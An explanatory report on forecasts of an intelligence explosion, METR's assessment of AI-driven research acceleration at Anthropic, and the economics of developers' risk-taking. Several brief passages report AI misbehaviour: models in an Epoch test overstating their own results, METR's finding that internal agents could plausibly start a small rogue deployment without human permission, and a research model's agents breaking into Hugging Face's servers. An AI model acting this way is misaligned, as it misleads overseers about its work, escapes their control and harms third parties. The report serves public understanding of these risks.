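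A loop that slows over time could still bring rapid progress if it starts fast. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. That is very roughly the yearly pace of all AI progress in 2025, but the improvement would start from systems that can already do AI research on their own. Ord makes a similar point with a simpler case. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

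### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate and presents it alongside earlier ones, including those by Ho and Whitfill for language models and by Erdil and colleagues for chess programs.

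| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed chips | Several fields of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Image recognition, with adjustments |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Chess programs |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Computing needed to run AI models |

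Most of the central values are a little above 1, but only one of the ranges lies wholly above it. The estimates also involve a good deal of judgement. Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch's 1.4 and doubled it to 2.8, because better training makes models smarter as well as cheaper. They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training. Then they lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make easy discoveries on ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because ideas will probably have become harder to find by 2030. Each adjustment is reasonable but larger than the gap between the final answer and 1, so a modest mistake in any of them could change the forecast from an explosion to a fizzle, or the reverse.

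Tadepalli simulated 200,000 combinations of inputs, varying all of them across the range of published evidence, and 49 percent led to an explosion. He warns that this figure is not a probability. By far the largest source of uncertainty was how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at the same quality of work. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten, and companies could narrow the range by publishing their own figures.

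Forecasts that give probabilities are also uncertain. Eth and Davidson give a software intelligence explosion a 30 to 60 percent chance if AI does all AI research, chips stay fixed and people do not step in to prevent it. Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with 8 as their middle guess. They see about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. They call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and ask readers not to trust the exact figures.

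All these forecasts begin after AI has taken over the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues studied how AI speeds up its own development today, while people are still involved. They calculated that a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9 percent and rising.

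Better measurements would not settle the matter completely. Ord shows that whether growth explodes depends on the whole future path of returns, so r measured over a few years is only limited evidence. There is also a problem with S, because a model in which software mainly makes AI cheaper describes a growing number of researchers rather than smarter ones, which some problems may need. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

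### Would experiments run short of computing power?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so if a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait in a queue. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and computing power. A value above 1 means that more research effort can make up for limited computing power, while a value below 1 means that it cannot do so for long. If the value is below 1, an intelligence explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers alone could have started one.

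Whitfill and Wu gathered figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing is a good substitute for researchers' work, companies should have shifted heavily towards computing, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 2.58. That is high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

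But frontier models were also growing, so testing an idea at nearly full scale took more computing power each year, and the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

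The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models, which was the original point of dispute. The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used one third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The two figures may rest on different definitions of experiments, but the gap between them is large.

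Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers would find ways around the shortage of computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Careful AI workers could catch bugs before a run begins, stop it once the result is clear, and learn more from it afterwards. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. That example gives the argument some support, but OpenAI was predicting how a known method would scale, and an AI researcher would need to know whether a new method still works at full size.

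The shortage would therefore probably slow the loop, but nobody knows by how much. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, which lies between the two results. If the true value is near zero, their forecasts are much too high. Tadepalli's 49 percent comes from a model that leaves this bottleneck out.

### Would people remain the bottleneck?

AI might do most of the research and still need people for the rest. Suppose an improvement takes 100 hours of work, and AI reduces 95 of those hours to almost nothing. A person still has to work the other five hours, so research becomes at most 20 times faster, however good the AI gets at its share. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't speed up come to take most of the total time.

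A twentyfold speed-up would still be enormous, and the limit would rise as AI took over more of the remaining tasks. Tadepalli estimated how fast this would happen using METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combined this with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and calculated that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. On that estimate, the human share of the work shrinks faster than an explosion requires. In 80 percent of his simulations, progress was limited more by how quickly AI became cheaper to run than by the work left to people.

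The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that length determines how hard a task is for AI. An experienced researcher may need only an hour to choose which of ten experiments is worth running, and AI may still choose badly. Ord observes that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

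Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help most with the parts of research where answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. This would produce temporary growth spurts. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double in speed, and further progress has to come from work that AI may be worse at. An outsider who saw a company's research suddenly accelerate couldn't easily tell such a spurt from the beginning of an explosion.

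### How far away are the limits?

Training a new model takes months, which also slows the loop. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Ord doubts that the time can shrink indefinitely. But all three agree that runs could become much shorter than they are today, and if so, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. A delay of several months could matter a lot to people outside the company.

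The ultimate limits of software are harder to judge. Eth and Davidson see no reason why they should lie just above the level of a human researcher, since humans are only the first animals clever enough to do science. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before reaching its limits. Part of this estimate rests on their assumption that training an AI able to do AI research takes about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs while growing up, so training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. The rest, they admit, involves a fair amount of guesswork about how far a learning system could surpass the brain.

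Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. That is about a year of AI progress at recent rates, by Davidson and Houlden's conversion. Making that much progress in a month would be serious, but it would probably not put one company too far ahead for others to catch up.

### One project or many?

If AI research accelerates, it might do so in one company or across the whole industry. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. He argued that human brains differ only modestly in design from chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. A project that found a few deep insights might make a similar leap in ability, and its AI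 could then improve itself faster than anyone could copy it.

Hanson expected many projects to advance together. He thought a capable mind needs a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that no single team would produce most of them. Teams would buy, license and copy one another's work, as firms do in other industries. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow far faster, but neither had given one village or factory control of everyone else.

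In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would change the world gradually. He reasoned that before anybody builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that will already be very valuable and widely used. He therefore predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this gradual change would be faster than any economic growth in history. At its current pace, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double.

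The events described so far favour Hanson and Christiano on who is in the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other, which suggests that neither was far ahead. Frontier AI also needs huge data centres and large staffs, so a small unknown team is unlikely to overtake everybody. But all this happened before AI had taken over AI research, so Yudkowsky's prediction about what happens afterwards remains untested.

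The growth model shows why the lead might then widen. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart and neither learns from the other. In the accelerating case, the leader's software is 1.5 times as good as its rival's after one year, 5 times as good after three years, and 16 times as good three months later. In the slowing case, the lead falls from 1.4 times after one year to 1.2 times after three. The value of r therefore matters to the takeoff dispute, because a lead of a few months could become very important if r is well above 1, while Hanson's picture is much more likely if r is below 1.

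### What a takeoff would mean for outsiders

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. To gain one, a company with software 16 times better than a competitor's must still turn that software into economic, political or military power. Davidson and Houlden sketch how six years of progress might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. A government would have good reason to worry about a private workforce like that, even if nobody could say exactly what it would do.

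*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the debate over whether such a lead could give one state a decisive advantage over others. Some analysts fear that superintelligent AI could make nuclear deterrents useless by finding an enemy's submarines or building a missile defence without gaps. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal the leader's methods before it can benefit from them. Rendall and colleagues add that the fear of a decisive advantage is dangerous even if it is mistaken, because a state that expects to lose its deterrent may be quick to attack in a crisis. People in other countries would be exposed to that danger too.

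If Yudkowsky is right, outsiders might have months or only days to respond, and could rely only on rules and safeguards already in place. If Christiano is right, they would see years of economic upheaval first, enough time to hold elections and pass laws. If Hanson is right, they would also have time, and they would have choices because they could buy from or regulate several competing firms.

Christiano's warning signs depend on companies selling their slightly worse systems. If a company keeps such a system for its own research, the economy will show little sign of it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, *narrow* acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Economic statistics might then miss an acceleration that was already well under way. Counting chips, as many proposals for regulating AI do, would not help much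 either. Eth and Davidson point out that rapid software progress would soon make such measures out of date. Governments would need to know what was happening inside the companies.

The views also differ on whose decisions matter. If Yudkowsky is right, the leading project's choices about safety and use would affect everyone and other companies' choices would matter little, so the case for giving outsiders a say in that project would be very strong. If Hanson or Christiano is right, a cautious company could change less alone, because a competitor would soon do what it refused to do. Outsiders would then have more reason to seek common rules for the industry than to influence any single laboratory. The lead calculation suggests a position between these, in which competition limits what one company can decide while growth is steady, but limits it less the more growth accelerates.

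### Two views of the pace

The best-known illustration of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its best models mainly to speed up its own research. In 2027 it develops an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and, within months, one that outperforms the best AI researchers. Staff find signs that this second system is misaligned. The public learns of the danger from a leaked memo, and a small committee of executives and officials decides whether to slow down. The scenario has an ending for each choice, and in both, most of the people affected have no part in the decision.

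The forecast behind *AI 2027* allows eight months between the superhuman programmer and a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more until AI is superintelligent at every kind of thinking. Davidson and Houlden translate this, very roughly, into ten years of progress in 13 months, and their own model gives about a 20 percent chance of something faster. Their support is only partly independent, because they used some of *AI 2027*'s estimates to choose their starting speed. Still, it suggests that the scenario is towards the fast end of what informed people expect, but not absurd.

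Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with a different part of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the idea that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they argue that AI's effects will arrive at the pace of change in people and organisations. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Rendall and colleagues report a similar argument from other sceptics, who point out that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything.

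Slow adoption is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden economic change. A hospital must test a new drug, train its staff and satisfy its regulator, however quickly an AI designed the drug. Many of the benefits and many of the job losses from an intelligence explosion would therefore reach people slowly.

The objection is much weaker for harms that do not require anyone to adopt the technology. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's research model when the model's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. A company, a thief or a misaligned system that used AI to attack computers would not have to wait for its victims to reorganise. Slow institutions could make such attacks worse, because defence often depends on adopting new technology, such as replacements for weakened cryptography.

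## Is AI research already speeding itself up, and how much can outsiders see?

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually start from when AI does all AI research. By late 2026 AI was doing a large part of it under human direction, so researchers could begin to measure whether the work had become faster. The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take much of this on trust.

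### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR called this access unprecedented, but Anthropic could decline requests, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

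The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its central estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
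|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is only the scores catching up with the models' abilities. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case the lower figure may be the misleading one. METR did not choose between these explanations, and an outsider has little basis for doing so.

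Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had scored far above the previous trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an independent analysis of the jump, raised the possibility that Anthropic had simply used an unusual amount of computing power, but its author could find no reliable figures to check this against. METR had seen figures that outsiders lacked, so it confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation for the acceleration since October 2025.

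METR was much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence for AI's share and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. The 80 percent figure is therefore a judgement by people who saw a lot of data, rather than a measurement.

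All these figures concern well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR did not know how well they apply to broader, vaguer work. It also warned that Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to the benchmarks, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR said that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", although METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

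That reason is plausible. A rival could save months of work by learning which techniques had worked, and if AI is moving too fast, helping several companies move faster would make the problem worse. But readers cannot judge whether every removal served that purpose, because they have only METR's list of what is missing. The list includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that this makes the public depend on its judgement more than METR would like.

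Readers can still check some of the argument by looking up the scores of released models, following the calculation based on AECI, and seeing how the estimate changes under other methods. However, Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The scores of recent internal models, for which outsiders have to rely on Anthropic, show a sustained acceleration, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

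The result surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, who thinks the surprise was avoidable, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, so much of the result was already public, though the reasons for it were not.

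Full publication would probably not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. But publication would have let more people try to interpret the evidence, including some with less reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion on that question, and the public has no other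 way to answer it.

### An alarm set at a factor of two

Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for handling dangerous abilities in the company's models. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

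In its published August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

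Readers of the public version therefore got a firmer answer than Anthropic had given in private, although Anthropic also said publicly that it had become less confident. Benzinga (2026) reported that this was because the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, which happens when models do too well for a test to measure further improvement.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text, believes Anthropic has crossed it by now. Anthropic told prospective investors this autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

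Some of this disagreement may come from different comparisons. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace, while in August Anthropic compared it with the pace it would have had without AI. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7. Both "twice as fast as before" and "not yet by a factor of 2" could then be true.

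An outside reviewer with private access had already proved useful in the spring. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that readers with only Anthropic's summary of the survey could not have spotted.

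### How much of the work is Claude's?

Anthropic's own figures rise much more steeply than METR's. Earlier in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its software. By September the share was above 90 percent, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic also said in the filing that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

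Writing code is only part of research, so the share of research that Claude leads would be more informative. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models as raters. They can read far more records than human raters, but a model that misjudges what counts as leading a project will repeat the mistake across the whole sample. Even if the 26 percent estimate is wrong, the rise is large enough that something has probably changed.

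*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites a different kind of figure from OpenAI, which stated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures the effort of AI agents but not how much that effort achieved.

Tom's Hardware noted that the Anthropic figures it reported were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to make its product look powerful. Anthropic also has a reason to publicly appear to be below its own threshold, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

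### Why asking the staff does not settle it

Researchers could ask people how much AI helps them. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI let them produce four times as much. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, some estimates reached twelve times. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered them without much thought.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is skeptical of the March figure in its title. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if its technical staff worked four hours for every hour on the clock, at everything from coding to meetings, which the essay considers very unlikely. The essay was a response to Mythos, written before Anthropic had its autumn models.

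People may also confuse speed with value. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of AI's effect on the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave some of the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about an earlier experiment.

In that experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, METR randomly decided when experienced open-source programmers could use AI. The programmers took about 20 percent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed in late 2026, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

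METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but could not get a reliable result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained were probably the ones AI helped least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it struggled to time people who ran several agents at once. Random assignment is the best way to isolate AI's effect, but AI's usefulness has made it much harder to carry out.

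### From lines of code to research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the true gain.

Kwa began with a standard economic formula that combines two kinds of work:

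research output = (code)^β · (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. "Everything else" includes thinking, writing and running experiments. If AI helps only with coding, the second term stays the same, and multiplying code by eight multiplies research output by 8^β. Kwa assumed β was one half, which gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Each researcher would then get as much done as if they did everything 2.8 times as fast.

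The formula assumes a particular balance between coding and other work. Researchers would spend less time coding if extra code were nearly useless without extra thinking, and more if code could replace much of the other work. Kwa found that when the amount of code has risen eightfold, the gain stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions about this balance. When Kwa allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

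The larger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. AI often writes longer programs to do the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was wide. Correcting for that would bring Kwa's estimate down to about 2. Researchers also ask AI for things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project, and some may write more code because it has become fun.

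Kwa thought these effects would have to be very large to bring the gain below 2, and settled on about 2.5. Others at METR disagreed. One colleague suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half the remaining code might be nearly worthless. The amount of useful code would then have grown about 2.7-fold instead of eightfold, and the same formula would give a gain of only 1.6. Another objection is that much of the new code goes into Anthropic's commercial products, which does not make the next model arrive sooner.

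Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity gains would overstate the effect on progress, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa used a rule of thumb from Greenblatt in which making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast. To double the overall pace, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

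Cotra made a similar argument in reverse, starting from METR's finding. Models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grew no faster than before and the pace of progress still doubled, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and people. If the two matter equally, researchers' productivity must have risen by the square of that speedup, which is four to nine times. Cotra then raised the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

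This argument is useful, but each step enlarges any error in the one before. Squaring 1.5 gives 2.25, while squaring 3 gives 9, and METR's range for the overall pace is wide enough to allow very different answers. Cotra acknowledged that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The estimate's agreement with the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls is weak support, since METR put little weight on those polls.

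The newest figure for code, 45, is not much help either. Using it in Kwa's formula in place of eight gives 6.7, within Cotra's range of four to nine, but the result now depends heavily on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. The same model gives about 3.7 if substitution is hard and about 12 if it is easy. It is also hard to believe that engineers became five times as useful between the second quarter and the third. The number of lines of code is probably becoming a less informative measure of research with each new model.

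### AI working on its own

Tests of AI working without human help show much less dramatic results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

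In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human scientists had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering. The original scientists judged the results and rejected both.

These small experiments covered one training method and two research questions, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. They are still good evidence that a company could not yet leave its research to AI. METR reached the same view from inside Anthropic, finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers there described "signs of life".

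These failures do not contradict METR's estimate that progress has doubled. An AI that is poor at choosing what to try can still save an expert weeks of work once the expert has chosen. In April, Anthropic described the acceleration as concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Anthropic also tests internally how much each new model can speed up training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most with this kind of easily checked work.

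The tests may soon become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. And companies do much of their research with models the public does not have.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

The *internal-external gap* is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best released model. METR's assessment included a chart of both for Anthropic. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, used this chart to calculate the daily gap from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 points on AECI (4.5 to 5.4, depending on how one counts).

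Brinton wants companies to use only released models for their research, but the calculation does not depend on that view. The size of the gap depends on when an internal model counts as available. METR's chart used the date when most Anthropic employees could use a model, so if a smaller team had it earlier, the real gap was larger.

The number of months a 5-point gap represents depends on how fast scores rise. At a hypothetical 10 points a year, a company whose best model scores 5 points above the one it sells is six months ahead of its product, and at 20 points a year it is three months ahead. When progress is faster, a company could therefore release its models sooner and still keep the same lead in capability, so a short delay before release is less reassuring.

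Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, wrote in September that Astra, before its general release, had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage. He said it had made staff so productive that OpenAI brought some of its plans forward by six months. He was promoting a new product, but his account fits the general pattern. The gap also has no natural end for models a company never means to release, such as the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

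Outsiders have occasionally examined internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The assessment covered February and March 2026, and METR expected the danger to grow within months.

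The public can therefore be fairly confident that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but much less confident about how much. It knows far less about future progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the following year, which matters because one cannot tell from a doubled pace alone whether the returns to research are above 1. But the material Anthropic removed included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and the company's own forecasts for a future model.

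## Who gains and who pays when one developer decides for everyone?

Outsiders have only partial information about how fast AI research is moving inside Anthropic, and the company decides for itself whether to continue. Even an honest and competent company may decide badly for everyone else, because most of the possible losses from advanced AI would fall on people outside it. But waiting may harm outsiders too, since some might die of diseases that AI could have helped cure.

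### Private and social accounts

Suppose a developer sees a 5 percent chance that its project will end in disaster. It would keep $2 trillion if the project succeeded and could lose no more than the $1 trillion it owns. Its expected gain is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1, or $1.85 trillion. A disaster would cost the world, including the developer, $100 trillion. The table compares cases in which success is worth $4 trillion and $10 trillion to the world.

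| | Developer | Everyone, smaller success | Everyone, larger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (95%) | +$2 trillion | +$4 trillion | +$10 trillion |
| Disaster (5%) | −$1 trillion | −$100 trillion | −$100 trillion |
| Expected result | +$1.85 trillion | −$1.2 trillion | +$4.5 trillion |
| Risk at which the expected result is zero | 67% | 3.8% | 9.1% |

The developer expects the same profit whether its project is good or bad for the world, so it cannot tell which from its own accounts. The dollar figures are invented, but the 5 percent risk is lower than some developers' own estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

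The gap also affects how much a developer spends on safety. The developer has $3 trillion at stake between success and disaster, so cutting the risk from 5 percent to 2.5 percent would be worth $75 billion to it. The same cut would be worth $2.6 trillion to the world in the first case and $2.75 trillion in the second. A company may therefore do too little safety work even on a project that the world should want.

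In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much spending would be justified by the benefits to society as a whole. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 percent a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

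A defender of private development can fairly object that the result in the first case depends on the $100 trillion figure for a disaster. If a disaster would cost less than $76 trillion, the project is good for the world even when success is worth only $4 trillion. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses can also give up projects that would benefit the world, because inventors often keep only a small part of what their inventions are worth. A developer that could keep only $50 billion of a $10 trillion success would expect to lose $2.5 billion, and would sensibly give up a project worth $4.5 trillion to everyone. Profit can therefore lead developers to pursue harmful projects or abandon beneficial ones, and it is most dangerous as a guide when the developer keeps a lot of the gain and others bear nearly all the loss.

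### Developers live in the same world

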